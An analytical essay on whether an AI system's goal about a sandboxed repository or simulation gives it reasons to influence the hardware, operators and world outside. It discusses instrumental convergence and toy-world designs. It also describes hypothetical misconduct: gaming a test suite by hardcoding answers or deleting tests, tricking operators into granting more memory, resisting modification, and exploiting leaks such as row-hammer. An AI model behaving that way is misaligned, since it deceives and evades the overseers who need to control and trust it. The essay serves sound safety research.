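# How AI goals about a sandbox or codebase reach the physical world that runs it

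## Sandboxes, repositories and the machines and people that run them

A sandbox is a computing environment designed to limit what a program inside it can affect. Developers put AI systems in sandboxes to train them, measure what they can do and have them do ordinary work such as repairing software. The tasks usually mention only things inside the sandbox, such as a folder of code, a simulated robot or a game. But those things exist only because of computers outside the sandbox, which people have to maintain and pay for. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence gives an AI system with a goal about something inside the sandbox any stake in what happens outside it.

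Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of every change, so that they can see who changed what and go back to an earlier version. Most repositories also contain a test suite, which is a set of short programs called tests. Each test runs a piece of the project's code on a known input and compares the output with the right answer, and the suite passes when every test passes. Many teams also set up an automated test server, a machine that fetches a fresh copy of the repository after each change, runs the suite and posts the result where the whole team can see it.

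A simulator is a program that computes, step by step, how a system would behave, given its present state and the rules by which that state changes. A simulated robot arm is a list of numbers that the simulator keeps updating, so it has no weight and takes up no space. A sandbox can contain a simulator or a repository, and its wall is made of software and hardware, such as settings that stop a program from opening network connections or reading someone else's files. The host is everything outside the sandboxed state that makes that state what it is, from the machines to the institution that owns them.

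### A coding agent and its host

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands over many steps without a person approving each one. Suppose its operators give it a repository holding a small library for converting times between time zones, and tell it to make the test suite pass. Three of the four hundred tests fail. The agent reads those three tests, finds the functions they call, changes some lines, runs the suite and tries again until nothing fails. The test server then repeats the run on a clean copy and posts "tests passed".

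The nearest layer of the host is its files and processes. The library looks up time zones in a table that the operating system keeps elsewhere on the disk. If somebody deletes that table, dozens of tests fail even though the agent's code has not changed.

The files are stored and run on machines with processors, memory and disks, and the test server downloads other people's libraries from an online index. If a disk fails halfway through a run, the run produces an error instead of a result, and the repository may be lost too. The machines depend on buildings and power. A power cut ends the run unless the building has a generator, and a cooling failure ends it if the machines have to shut down.

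Operators administer the sandbox and the machines it runs on. If an operator resets the sandbox to yesterday's copy, the reset erases the agent's edits, and the same three tests fail again. An institution, such as a company or a university, owns the system. If it cancels the project's budget, the operators switch the server off and nobody runs the test suite anymore.

The outer layers affect the tests only through the inner ones. A cancelled budget, for example, makes no difference to the suite until an operator acts on it and a machine stops. How much the host matters to a goal about the test suite depends a good deal on how long the suite has to keep passing. Over a ten-minute run, the agent could ignore disks, power and budgets and almost never be worse off, but over ten years failures in some of them are close to certain.

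### What it takes to have a goal

The developers of the coding agent may record the share of tests that pass after each attempt and use that score to adjust the system, but the system need not have a goal for them to do this. Whether it has a goal depends on how it chooses its actions. Under a workable definition from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), a system plans towards a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and those outcomes are its goal.

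Ngo and colleagues give the example of PlaNet, an agent that learned to estimate the current state of its surroundings, predict how an action would change that state, and predict the reward a state would bring. At each step, PlaNet drafts many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and the total reward it would bring, and uses these predictions to refine its plan. Anyone looking for PlaNet's goal knows which component to inspect. A language model has no such separate component, and Ngo and colleagues left open how far single networks of this kind plan towards outcomes they represent internally.

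An agent can learn to pursue something other than what it is scored on, as Ngo and colleagues show with an experiment in a simple game. The experimenters rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the experimenters then tested the agent on levels with more keys than boxes, it kept gathering keys, even though most were no longer useful. Its behaviour was better described as aiming at keys than at opening boxes.

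Finding out which goal a system has, or whether it has one at all, is harder than the definition suggests. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate small mazes that it could see in full. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded in all 100 attempts, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. This is a very simple case of means-end behaviour, and the prompt had explained what keys and doors were for. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Some of the apparent planning may therefore have been attraction to keys. The team also trained classifiers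 on the model's internal activity and recovered a coarse map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the target, so the behaviour was not purely reflexive.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical. They use the example of a mouse heading for cheese at one end of a maze. Its path doesn't show whether it wants that piece or any piece, or whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to have it. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a chosen model of the agent fits its behaviour. Even without accepting that conclusion, we can see the difficulty for the coding agent. In ordinary use, an agent that aims at correct code and one that aims at the message "tests passed" may type exactly the same commands. To tell them apart, we would need to see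 what they do in an unusual situation where the two outcomes diverge.

A goal also has a scope, which is the part of the world and the period of time in which it ranks outcomes as better or worse. "This suite passes at the end of this run" has a narrow scope, while "This suite passes every night from now on" covers the same four hundred tests over a much longer time. Ngo and colleagues reserve the term "broadly-scoped" for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. They use the old example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone destroys it on the way. The robot therefore has a reason to survive, but only for as long as the errand takes.

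### Ends, means and the sandbox wall

Philosophers call a goal terminal, or final, if it is pursued for its own sake, and instrumental if it is pursued because it serves another goal. Getting coffee is the robot's terminal goal, and survival is an instrumental one. If the coding agent's terminal goal is passing tests, then installing a missing library is an instrumental goal. A system can have an instrumental incentive to influence something that isn't part of its terminal goal if doing so would help achieve that goal.

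The claim that many different final goals make the same means useful goes back, in its present form, to Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, he reduced the argument to one example. A chess player whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, because it can't play while switched off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental values would raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations",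 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's: survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom applied the thesis to a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside one small volume of space. He wrote that it would still have reasons to gather resources far beyond that volume, because it could use them to compute better ways of arranging the inside and to build defences around it. The same argument, applied to a repository instead of a volume of space, is the strongest form of the worry about sandboxed goals. But it concerns an agent that can easily obtain outside resources, and Bostrom himself says that agents without the technology for this may often find it not worth the effort. He also observes that software, which can copy itself, may have little reason to preserve any particular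 machine.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the point about boundaries into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into n regions, each in some state s_i, and give the agent a utility function that is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent is indifferent to region i if U_i is constant, meaning that whatever happens there adds the same amount to total utility. It may still act there, because actions in one region can yield resources that make new actions possible in another. The paper proves that if actions in such a region can gain the agent resources without permanent loss, and without using resources its plan needs elsewhere, then adding those actions to the plan never lowers the agent's utility.

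The result guarantees only that extra resources leave the agent no worse off. The agent does better only if its best plan includes an action that those resources make possible. A coding agent that can repair three tests on the machine it already has would gain nothing from a second machine. The model also gives the agent no reason to leave the indifferent region alone. This was the paper's main point, made in response to writers who expected powerful AI systems to ignore whatever they did not care about.

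Others doubt how much behaviour such arguments predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise have several goals that limit one another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its ultimate goals.

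Another objection is that the thesis does not apply to sandboxed goals. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes this case with the chess program. It argues that the program's designers define its goal relative to a search space, the positions and moves of chess, and that the goal has no meaning outside that space. On this view, manipulating the wider world does not count as a move for the program. The writer grants that a system that can act beyond chess might well find the tactics Omohundro describes, and thinks nobody should be surprised if it does.

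A chess program outputs only chess moves, but a coding agent issues commands to a real operating system. What those commands can reach depends on how well the sandbox is built. Even if the agent's goal concerns only the repository, its actions may affect things outside it.

The standard reply to the objection is that the wall is itself part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter him. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Most theories of rational action describe Alexei, but any real AI system is in Emmy's position. The coding agent looks like Alexei in the diagram of its sandbox, with one channel in and one channel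 out, but the agent, the repository and the wall may all be processes on a single machine. The separation therefore depends on engineering that can fail, though this doesn't show that the agent has any reason to want it to fail.

Whether a goal confined to a sandbox gives an AI system a reason to influence anything outside it matters in practice. If it doesn't, engineers would have a fairly simple safety measure, since they could let a very capable system design engines in a simulated world and copy out the designs that worked. If it does, even an ordinary instruction like "make the tests pass" might give a capable enough system a reason to keep the server running against its owners' wishes. The question became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents with sandboxed tasks reached computers outside their sandboxes, though that alone does not show what they were aiming at. The answer depends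 first on what "the tests pass" refers to, which could be a mathematical fact about the code, the condition of a particular machine, or a message in a log.

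## What a goal about a test suite or simulation is a goal about

The coding agent's instruction was to make the test suite pass. This could refer to three things: the code being right, the server computing the right answers, or the message reading "tests passed". Each normally leads to the next, so one occurs without the others only when something breaks. To say what an agent that cares about one of them would then want, we have to specify exactly what its goal ranks. We usually do this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for better. The set of things that receive numbers is the function's domain, and each reading of the instruction gives a different domain.

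### Three utility functions

Call the library's code p, and write the four hundred tests as pairs (x_1, y_1) to (x_400, y_400), each an input and its right answer. The definition of the programming language settles what p outputs on an input x, much as the rules of arithmetic settle a sum. Call that output p(x). On the abstract reading, the goal is about these outputs:

U_abstract(p(x_1), …, p(x_400)) = 1 if p(x_i) = y_i for every i, and 0 otherwise

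This goal's domain consists of lists of a mathematical function's outputs, with no machine, place or date in them. An agent with this goal would still run the tests, but only to get information, as someone might use a pocket calculator to find a sum without caring what happens to the calculator.

On the physical reading, the goal is about what certain machines do. Its domain is a set of histories, where a history h gives the complete state of those machines at every moment over some stretch of time. If the machine is the test server and the stretch is the coming year, the function could be:

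U_physical(h) = the share of nights in h on which the server runs all four hundred tests and every output matches

A history of this kind consists of voltages and magnetised spots, so the definition needs a rule for reading them as symbols. The usual rule counts a high voltage in a transistor as a 1 and a low voltage as a 0, which is why *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions)* (2019) describes the bit as a bridge between materiality and abstraction. The definition also has to distinguish running a test from imitating a run. In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book about virtual worlds, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a physical system computes something only if it has a certain causal and counterfactual structure. Roughly, its later states must depend on its earlier ones, so that a different start would have led to a different result. A server that replays last night's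 voltages from a recording fails this condition, because it would show the same results even if someone had broken the code since.

On the record reading, the goal is about a reported result. Let r_n be the message that the team's web page shows on night n:

U_record(r_1, …, r_365) = the share of nights on which r_n is "tests passed"

The web page is also stored on a machine, so an agent with this goal cares about something physical too. But the function gives the same number however the message got there, whereas U_physical gives a high number only if the tests ran.

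The same definitions work for a simulator. Its rule F computes the next state from the current state s_t and the agent's move a_t, so s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t). An abstract goal ranks sequences of states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, a physical goal ranks histories of the computers that compute those states, and a record goal ranks the scores that the simulator prints. Because t counts steps rather than seconds, the sequence is the same whether an hour or a year passes between step 5 and step 6.

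None of these functions has to match what the developer wanted, so an agent can satisfy her instruction on every reading and still fail her. She wants people in Lisbon and Jakarta to turn up to the same meeting at the same time, and the four hundred tests cover only a small sample of the cases where that matters. Suppose the agent replaces the library with a list of the four hundred inputs and their right answers. The new program scores 1 on the abstract function, the server computes four hundred matches every night, and the page truthfully shows "tests passed", but the program is useless for any date that isn't on the list.

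### Cases that separate the readings

The table gives verdicts for five cases. It assumes the abstract goal is about the agent's finished program and the original four hundred tests, the physical goal is about this test server over the coming year, and the record goal is about the message on the team's page, which another machine hosts. In the last row, the goal is about a simulation that should have finished within the year.

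| Case | Abstract reading | Physical reading | Record reading | Developer's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fire destroys the server, but a copy of the repository survives elsewhere | No change | Failure from that night on | Success for as long as the page keeps showing the old message | A small setback, since she can restore the copy |
| The page says "tests passed" while three tests fail | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure, and harder to notice |
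| The code is right, but a memory error turns one match into a mismatch | Success | Failure for that night | Failure for that night | Success, apart from an afternoon spent looking for a bug |
| Somebody deletes the tests and leaves the library alone | No change | Failure, since the server no longer runs them | Depends on what the test program reports when it finds no tests | No harm today, but the next mistake may go unnoticed |
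| Operators pause the simulation for a century and then resume it | No change | Failure, since the year is over | No final score within the year | Failure, since the people who wanted the result are dead |

Several of these verdicts depend on details that an ordinary instruction doesn't specify. If the physical goal had been about any machine that holds the repository, the fire would not have affected it once another machine took over the nightly run. If the memory error had instead turned a mismatch into a match, the abstract verdict would have been failure and the record verdict success. The physical verdict would then depend on whether "every output matches" describes what the server computed or what it should have computed.

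After the tests are deleted, "every test passes" is true of the empty suite, because no test fails. Deleting them could therefore satisfy an agent whose goal is that whatever tests are in the folder pass. It doesn't help an agent whose goal is that the program pass the original four hundred tests, because the program still gives the same answers to the same inputs.

The hundred-year pause is the clearest case of indifference. No state in the sequence contains any trace of it, so an agent with a purely abstract goal has no reason to mind. An agent with a physical goal might mind even if its goal had no deadline, because someone has to keep the saved state readable for a century or copy it to new machines before the old ones decay.

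None of the readings always matches the developer's judgment. The abstract reading matches it on the memory error but not on the century-long pause. The record reading matches it when a faulty page turns out to be right by luck, but that is no reason to prefer the record reading.

### The word "this" in "make this repository pass"

The abstract reading has an awkward consequence. When the agent starts work, the library fails three tests. The exact text of the library's code at that point will always fail them, whatever the agent does, because what a program outputs on a given input is a timeless fact. Editing a line produces a different text, with its own timeless fact, and leaves the first fact unchanged.

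A teacher might write 91 on a blackboard and tell a pupil to make the number on the board prime. The pupil can't make 91 itself prime, because it is 7 times 13, but can replace the 1 with a 7 to get 97, which is prime. The instruction is therefore about the chalk marks on the board, and arithmetic determines which marks satisfy it.

The repository works the same way. Let h_t be the state of the storage at time t, and let c be the rule for reading a program off it, so that c(h_t) is the program the repository contains at that moment. Write Pass(p) for the abstract function, which is 1 if p passes every test. The instruction then comes to:

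U(h) = Pass(c(h_t))

The agent can learn the value of Pass for a given program but can't change it. It can change c(h_t), which is a fact about storage, by saving a file. So the goal "make this repository pass" has an abstract component and a physical one, and the agent can act on the goal only through the physical one. A goal about a simulation has the same structure. Mathematics determines which state follows from a given series of moves, but which moves the simulator received depends on what happened in a computer.

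We could try to remove the physical component from the goal. Suppose the goal is only that there exists a program that passes all the tests. Whether one exists doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every action has the same utility. A better attempt treats the agent as a mathematical function g, which takes a description of a task and returns a program. The goal is then that Pass(g(task)) = 1. This goal is coherent and doesn't refer to a disk, and the hope that an AI system with an abstract goal would ignore its hardware relies on something like it. But it isn't what the instruction ordinarily means. If the agent worked out the right code but never saved it, the developer would correctly say that her repository still fails.

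If the repository only has to pass at one moment, a single save may be enough. If it has to go on passing, the natural formula is a sum over times:

U(h) = Pass(c(h_1)) + Pass(c(h_2)) + … + Pass(c(h_n))

Now suppose the disk burns at time 5. There is no program left to read, so c(h_5) has no value, and we have to decide how to score the missing terms. If we count a missing repository as a failing one, the agent loses a point for every moment after the fire, so it does better if the disk survives. If we drop those terms and average over the rest, the fire doesn't lower its score, and an agent that expects the library to start failing might do better without the disk. The instruction "keep this repository passing" doesn't determine which formula to use, and most developers will never have thought about it.

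Even Pass(p) depends on more than the text p. The library uses the operating system's time-zone table, which somebody has to update when a government abolishes summer time, and the same text may pass before the update and fail after it. We can keep the fact timeless by listing everything the outputs depend on and writing Pass(p, table, language version) instead of Pass(p). But which table and language version the computer contains is again a fact about storage.

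### Programs and what interprets them

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) makes the much stronger claim about this dependence that nobody can assess how software behaves apart from the hardware that interprets it. The paper starts with AIXI, an agent that exists only as a mathematical definition and predicts its surroundings by favouring the shortest programs that would reproduce what it has seen. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition has to specify a reference machine, an idealised computer on which the programs run. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the number of mistakes only by a constant, but it matters a great deal once the agent also acts. Bennett quotes a result by Leike and Hutter that AIXI is the most intelligent agent if intelligence is measured using the same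 reference machine that AIXI uses.

Bennett generalises from this by writing f_1 for the software, f_2 for the interpreter and f_3 for the world in which the system pursues its goals. The system's success is f_3(f_2(f_1)), which depends on f_2(f_1) and never on f_1 alone. Bennett thinks theorists who make claims about f_1 alone repeat Descartes's mistake of treating mind and body as two substances that interact through a gland in the brain. Bennett calls this mistake "computational dualism" and maintains that software is "nothing more than the configuration of hardware".

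If that is right, there would be no program apart from the machines for a goal to be about, which is a serious problem for the abstract reading. The only goals left would be about machines, either what they compute or what they display.

But the result about AIXI doesn't get us to hardware, because the reference machine in it is a mathematical object. The result implies that a goal about a program's outputs has to specify an interpreter, and the definition of a programming language, with a fixed table of time zones, does that. To get from interpreters to hardware, Bennett needs a further premise, that there is no "Platonic realm of pure math". Many philosophers would grant it, but people who grant it still try to prove theorems and mind if a proof turns out to be wrong, so someone can apparently pursue a mathematical goal without first settling whether mathematical objects exist.

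Bennett's formalism also leaves room for goals with narrow scope. It starts with a set of possible states of the whole environment and defines a statement as the set of states in which it is true. We can restrict the vocabulary to statements about a single computer and define a task by which outputs in that vocabulary are correct. The same statements are then true in any two states that differ only outside the computer. So even if everything is physical, a goal can rank outcomes solely by what happens inside one machine. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed, because physical embodiment restricts what a system can do. That conclusion is about ability, and a system with limited ability can still have a goal with any of these domains.

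### Whether simulated things are real

In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) defends virtual digitalism, the view that objects in virtual worlds are real digital objects. On this view a simulated robot arm is real, whereas people who suppose that a goal about the arm has nothing to do with the real world usually assume that it isn't. The French version, *Le virtuel et le réel*, explains that virtual objects are, to a first approximation, data structures, or organised blocks of data that exist because of computations, which exist because of physical processes on one or more computers. In the online world Second Life, each avatar (the figure a user controls) has a data structure on the company's servers. When an avatar picks up a coin, its data structure interacts with the coin's.

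Chalmers argues that virtual objects are digital objects because virtual objects have causal powers over one another and over users, and only digital objects really have those powers. He admits that this argument isn't decisive, because an opponent can reply that a virtual sword has powers only within a story, as Gandalf does. A second argument is that what we perceive is the cause of our experience, and in a virtual world that cause is a data structure. What users perceive can't be the picture on the screen, because several people can look at different pictures on different screens and still see the same virtual object, just as viewers with different televisions see the same actor.

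For a goal about a simulated arm, virtual digitalism favours the physical reading, since on that view the arm is part of a computer. The argument about screens also counts against the record reading, because it separates the object from anything that displays it. Chalmers's remarks about kinds of virtual thing help distinguish simulations from repositories. A virtual kitten is probably not a kitten, but a virtual calculator is a calculator, at least if it reproduces the workings and not just the look. A simulated robot arm is like the kitten because it can't lift a cup. A test suite is like the calculator because running a test in a sandbox is still running a test, so the sandboxed suite isn't an imitation of a "real" one somewhere else.

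"Data structure" can mean an abstract type, such as a list of three numbers in general, or one particular realisation of that type in a circuit. According to *The Virtual as Personal*, some critics took Chalmers to mean the type, and he clarified that he meant physical data structures, such as specific patterns of voltages. He answered these critics in Chalmers (2020), *The Virtual as the Digital*. On his view, then, a virtual sword is a physical data structure. But an agent could still have a goal about the abstract type and be indifferent to every particular realisation of it.

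Fictionalists hold that virtual objects don't really exist. McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality*, argue that neither a strong nor a weak version of Chalmers's realism is plausible. They build on Kendall Walton, who treated works of fiction as props in games of make-believe. Readers of *Dracula* are meant to imagine certain events based on its text, and players of a video game are meant to do the same based on its images and sounds. Claus Beisbart, who starts from scientific simulations, holds that a simulated galaxy belongs to a fictional model that the computer describes.

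These two versions of fictionalism suggest different readings of a goal about a virtual world. If the computer only describes a model, a memory error makes the description wrong but doesn't change the model, as on the abstract reading. If images and sounds are the props, what is true in the virtual world depends on what the computer outputs, which is close to the record reading.

*The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds* (Fraser, 2024) raises an objection to the props version that also applies to sandboxes. Suppose a player switches off the monitor and speakers and keeps pressing the button that makes her avatar walk forward. When she switches the monitor back on, the avatar is lying dead in a pit. It seems to have fallen through a trapdoor at some definite moment, although no image or sound of the fall ever existed. Fraser admits that he can't prove this to someone who doesn't share the intuition.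 The intuition is hard to reject for test suites, because servers run most tests with nobody watching, and a developer who finds a failure in the morning will want to know when in the night it happened.

### Copies, and who decides which one counts

Fraser isn't satisfied with virtual digitalism either. Chalmers allows a single virtual object to have duplicate data structures on several computers, and Fraser describes a case in which the duplicates disagree. Two people, A and B, play a shooting game over a slow connection, and each computer runs its own version of the game. On A's computer, A's avatar shoots B's avatar dead. Before B's computer receives this update, B's avatar, still alive there, shoots A's. If each data structure is enough to determine whether B's avatar is dead, then during that delay the avatar is both dead and not dead.

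Copies of a repository often differ. Suppose a developer repairs the library on her laptop, but the connection drops before the change reaches the server. Her copy now passes the tests while the server's copy still fails. The question of whether "the repository" passes has no answer until someone decides which copy counts, so teams agree to treat one copy as official.

That fits Fraser's own proposal, virtual socialism, on which states of computers make virtual facts true, but social and other circumstances explain why those states have that role. He compares this to a pound coin, which is a pound because it has certain physical qualities and the Royal Mint issued it. Laws and conventions explain why these things make it a pound. Once the conventions exist, nobody needs to have any particular attitude to the coin for it to remain a pound, even if it falls behind a sofa and everyone forgets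 about it.

On this view, operators and owners help determine what a goal about "this repository" refers to, but the agent doesn't necessarily have a stake in what they decide. If the goal refers to the copy that was official when the instruction arrived, the team can later adopt another copy without affecting whether the goal is met. If it refers to whichever copy the team currently treats as official, the agent could satisfy it either by repairing the code or by getting the team to adopt a copy that already passes the tests.

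Chalmers and his critics weren't trying to explain what an AI system would want, and we can't infer it from their theories. Chalmers compares the claim that virtual objects are digital with the discovery that water is H2O, which nobody could have made by looking at water. A person can want water without having any opinion about molecules, and if someone offered her a different liquid that did everything water does, we couldn't predict from the chemistry whether she would accept it. Similarly, an agent trained in a simulator might want something that is in fact a pattern of voltages, and be equally content with the same pattern on another machine, a correct calculation of the same states, or the printed score. Fictionalism wouldn't make an agent indifferent to hardware either, just as readers who know that Sherlock Holmes never lived may still want the stories to stay in print.

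An agent's choices in cases like those in the table would be better evidence. Suppose an agent learns that its code is right and that a memory error caused the one reported failure. If its goal is abstract, it has nothing left to do. If it wants the server to complete a clean run, or the page to show "tests passed", it has a reason to run the suite again. A page stuck on "tests passed" while the server still finds mismatches would separate those last two goals, because only the agent that wants the message could stop working. The test works only if the agent believes the fault is real.

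## Whether a goal about an abstract computation ignores the hardware

A memory error that spoiled only the report of an agent's work wouldn't affect a purely abstract goal. This might suggest that an agent with such a goal has no stake in its hardware, and so no reason to interfere with operators, owners or other people's computers. Alex Mennen made a strong case for a similar view in *Safely and Usefully Spectating on AIs Optimizing Over Toy Worlds*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed among the new posts on the AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website (MIRI, 2018).

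### One system under two descriptions

Mennen considers an AI that tries to bring about some result in a toy world, a small simulated world running on a computer. The AI can be described physically, as a program on a machine that is trying to put the machine running the toy world into a certain state. It can also be described abstractly, as a computational process in the mathematical sense that is trying to get a result in another such process. Both descriptions fit the same hardware doing the same calculations, but success means something different under each.

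Suppose the toy world contains simulated metal, fuel and air, and the AI has to design an engine that turns at least 40% of the fuel's energy into motion. Its best design so far reaches 38%. If the physical description is the accurate one, breaking into other computers to try more designs might help. A memory fault that changed the stored result from 38 to 41 might also help.

If the abstract description is accurate, the toy world's rule F, its starting state and the AI's moves mathematically determine the engine's efficiency. Changing the stored value from 38 to 41 would make the computer's record less accurate without improving the engine. Seizing every computer on Earth would not raise the efficiency either, so the AI has no incentive to seize any.

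Mennen thinks AIs closer to the abstract description would generally be safer, and that steering development towards them could delay more dangerous systems. He accepts that they would be limited. For example, they couldn't work out how to stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI, since that requires reasoning about the real world.

An AI with goals about a toy world could still do engineering. People would give the toy world physics and materials similar enough to ours that a design that works there should work in the real world. They would copy out the AI's design and build it. If the design was for an engine, for example, and the real one seized up, they would look for the difference between simulated and real physics that explained the failure, correct the simulation and run the AI again.

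*Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, a 2016 post, describes a similar use in medicine. Researchers would give an AI a library of possible drugs and the details of a site on a protein, and ask which drugs bind there. Many of its answers would be right only in the model. But according to the post, at least one of the top thousand should bind in reality, and if none did, researchers would learn how bad the model was.

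A commenter on Mennen's post doubted that anyone could build a toy world close enough to ours for this to work. Human designers rule out bad ideas using common sense that they often can't put into words, and a simulation doesn't include that common sense by default. Mennen agreed that this would limit the method, but replied that plenty of engineering needs no more explicit physics than we already have. Even if he is right, someone would still have to show that a real machine would behave as the abstract description predicts.

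### Whether the AI would want more computing power

The same comment argued that an AI with an abstract goal might still want more computing power, which it could use to think harder about engines while leaving the toy world unchanged. This is Benson-Tilsen and Soares's point about regions an agent is indifferent to, applied to the host. The commenter thought that to stop the AI from seeking more power, designers would have to make it want the result of running itself unmodified and with no extra power, which seemed very hard.

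Mennen replied that in his proposal the AI is abstract too. Let g again be the mathematical function that the AI computes, now including its limits on memory and running time, so that g(task) is the design it returns. Suppose the AI tricks its operators into giving it ten times the memory. The operators would then be simulating a different function on the larger machine. That function may well return a better engine, but g(task) stays the same. The trick uses some of g's limited running time and can't improve g's answer. An AI that reasons about itself as g would therefore discard the trick as a waste, and so would a machine that simulates g accurately.

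The commenter found this fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. After Mennen explained it again, they said it was clearer but weren't sure which of their beliefs had changed. Their hesitation is reasonable, because the argument requires an abstract self-model as well as an abstract goal. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem has an abstract goal, but she would still want a faster computer because she sees herself as a person in the physical world who can use one. Mennen's AI ignores faster computers because it sees itself as g, and its model of the world contains only g and the toy world.

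Armstrong (2015), in *How the virtual AI controls itself*, had tried to specify a program that would turn down outside help, whether the help was a change to its virtual world or an increase in its resources. Let V be the virtual world, which accepts a single output O from the program, let u be a utility function over V, and let T be a score that counts as good enough. Let P be the complete specification of an algorithm, down to the virtual machine it runs on and the amount of memory it has. Armstrong defines a statement r and a program Q:

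r(P, O, V, T) is true if running P on V produces O, and O is either empty or good enough, meaning that E(u|O) > T.

Q(V, P, T) searches for a non-empty O that makes r(P, O, V, T) true. It outputs that O if the search succeeds and ∅ if it fails.

E(u|O) is the expected utility of output O, and ∅ is an empty output, which amounts to giving up. Armstrong then replaces P with Q's own specification. The resulting program looks for an output that scores above T and that Q itself returns.

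This program has no reason to accept an offer to alter the virtual world, because E(u|O) refers to the unaltered world. An offer of more memory breaks a step in its reasoning. The program relies on an assumption like "if I prove that O scores above T, then Q returns O", which it can use only while "I" refers to Q. The amount of memory is part of Q's specification, so a program with more memory is no longer Q.

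Armstrong suggested this but didn't prove that it works. He also left the hardest parts, finding O and estimating its utility, to an imaginary superintelligence. He thought the program seems to reject small offers of extra resources and to be indifferent to large ones. Indifference is weaker protection than refusal, because any slight additional reason to accept would make the program accept.

*Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* describes another attempt, which failed, to design an AI that would know about the real world but disregard it. The designers would tell the AI to find the best action that a particular machine, A, could compute, and tell it that it was machine A. The AI would reason that machine A could calculate anything it could calculate itself. It would also see that this would stop being true if it changed itself, so it would leave itself alone. But the same reasoning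 gives it grounds to stop anyone else from changing it. The rule meant to keep the AI's knowledge of the real world out of its decisions instead gave it a preference about the real world. The post warns that the AI might devote part of itself to manipulating its surroundings.

### When the host leaks into the toy world

Mennen's argument applies to a physical machine only if the machine computes g and F correctly. A sandbox leaks when its host affects the computed state in a way that the sandbox's idealised description leaves out. Another comment under his post predicted that toy worlds would almost certainly be leaky, even if nobody noticed the leaks. It gave the example of quantum cryptography, which is perfectly secure in theory if each unit of information travels on a single particle. Early equipment sent several, and attackers could exploit the extra particles. Ordinary memory chips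 have a comparable weakness called row-hammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

Mennen distinguished the computation's effects on the world from the world's effects on the computation. Every simulation affects the world, if only because people look at the results, but this didn't worry him because the AI would have no incentive to shape those effects. He was more concerned about the world affecting the computation. He thought engineers could probably make hardware as reliable as they liked with enough error detection and correction, though he said he was no expert. He also mentioned designing the AI so that small errors would barely change its behaviour.

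A simple form of error correction stores every bit three times and uses the majority value. If each copy flips independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million, and more copies reduce it further. But this calculation assumes that the flips are independent. In row-hammer, the program's own activity causes the flips, and a search through enough patterns of activity might find one that flips two copies together. Redundancy therefore protects much less well against a process that benefits from errors than against random flips.

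The 2016 post suggests making the AI stop as soon as it suspects a leak. The AI knows the rules of its entire virtual machine, including the part that computes the AI itself, and it considers two hypotheses. H1 is that its model of the virtual world is entirely correct, and H2 is that bits sometimes flip at random. It also has a button, B, that ends the run. Its designers have it maximise

u* = r^(T_B) × ((u | H1) + (2 | H2))

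where u is its ordinary utility, between 0 and 1, T_B is the step at which it presses the button, and r is slightly less than 1, so that waiting costs something. If H1 is true, the AI gets u, and it may be worth waiting for u to rise. If H2 is true, it gets 2 whatever it has achieved, so it does best to press at once.

Suppose r = 0.99 and the engine design is worth 0.5 now and would be worth 0.6 after ten more steps. Let p be the AI's probability for H2, and assume it stays constant. Pressing now is worth 0.5(1 − p) + 2p, and pressing later is worth about 0.904 × (0.6(1 − p) + 2p). The AI keeps working if p is below about 18% and presses the button if p is higher. This also deals with some offers of extra computing power, because an AI that notices it has acquired abilities its model can't explain raises p and moves closer to shutting down.

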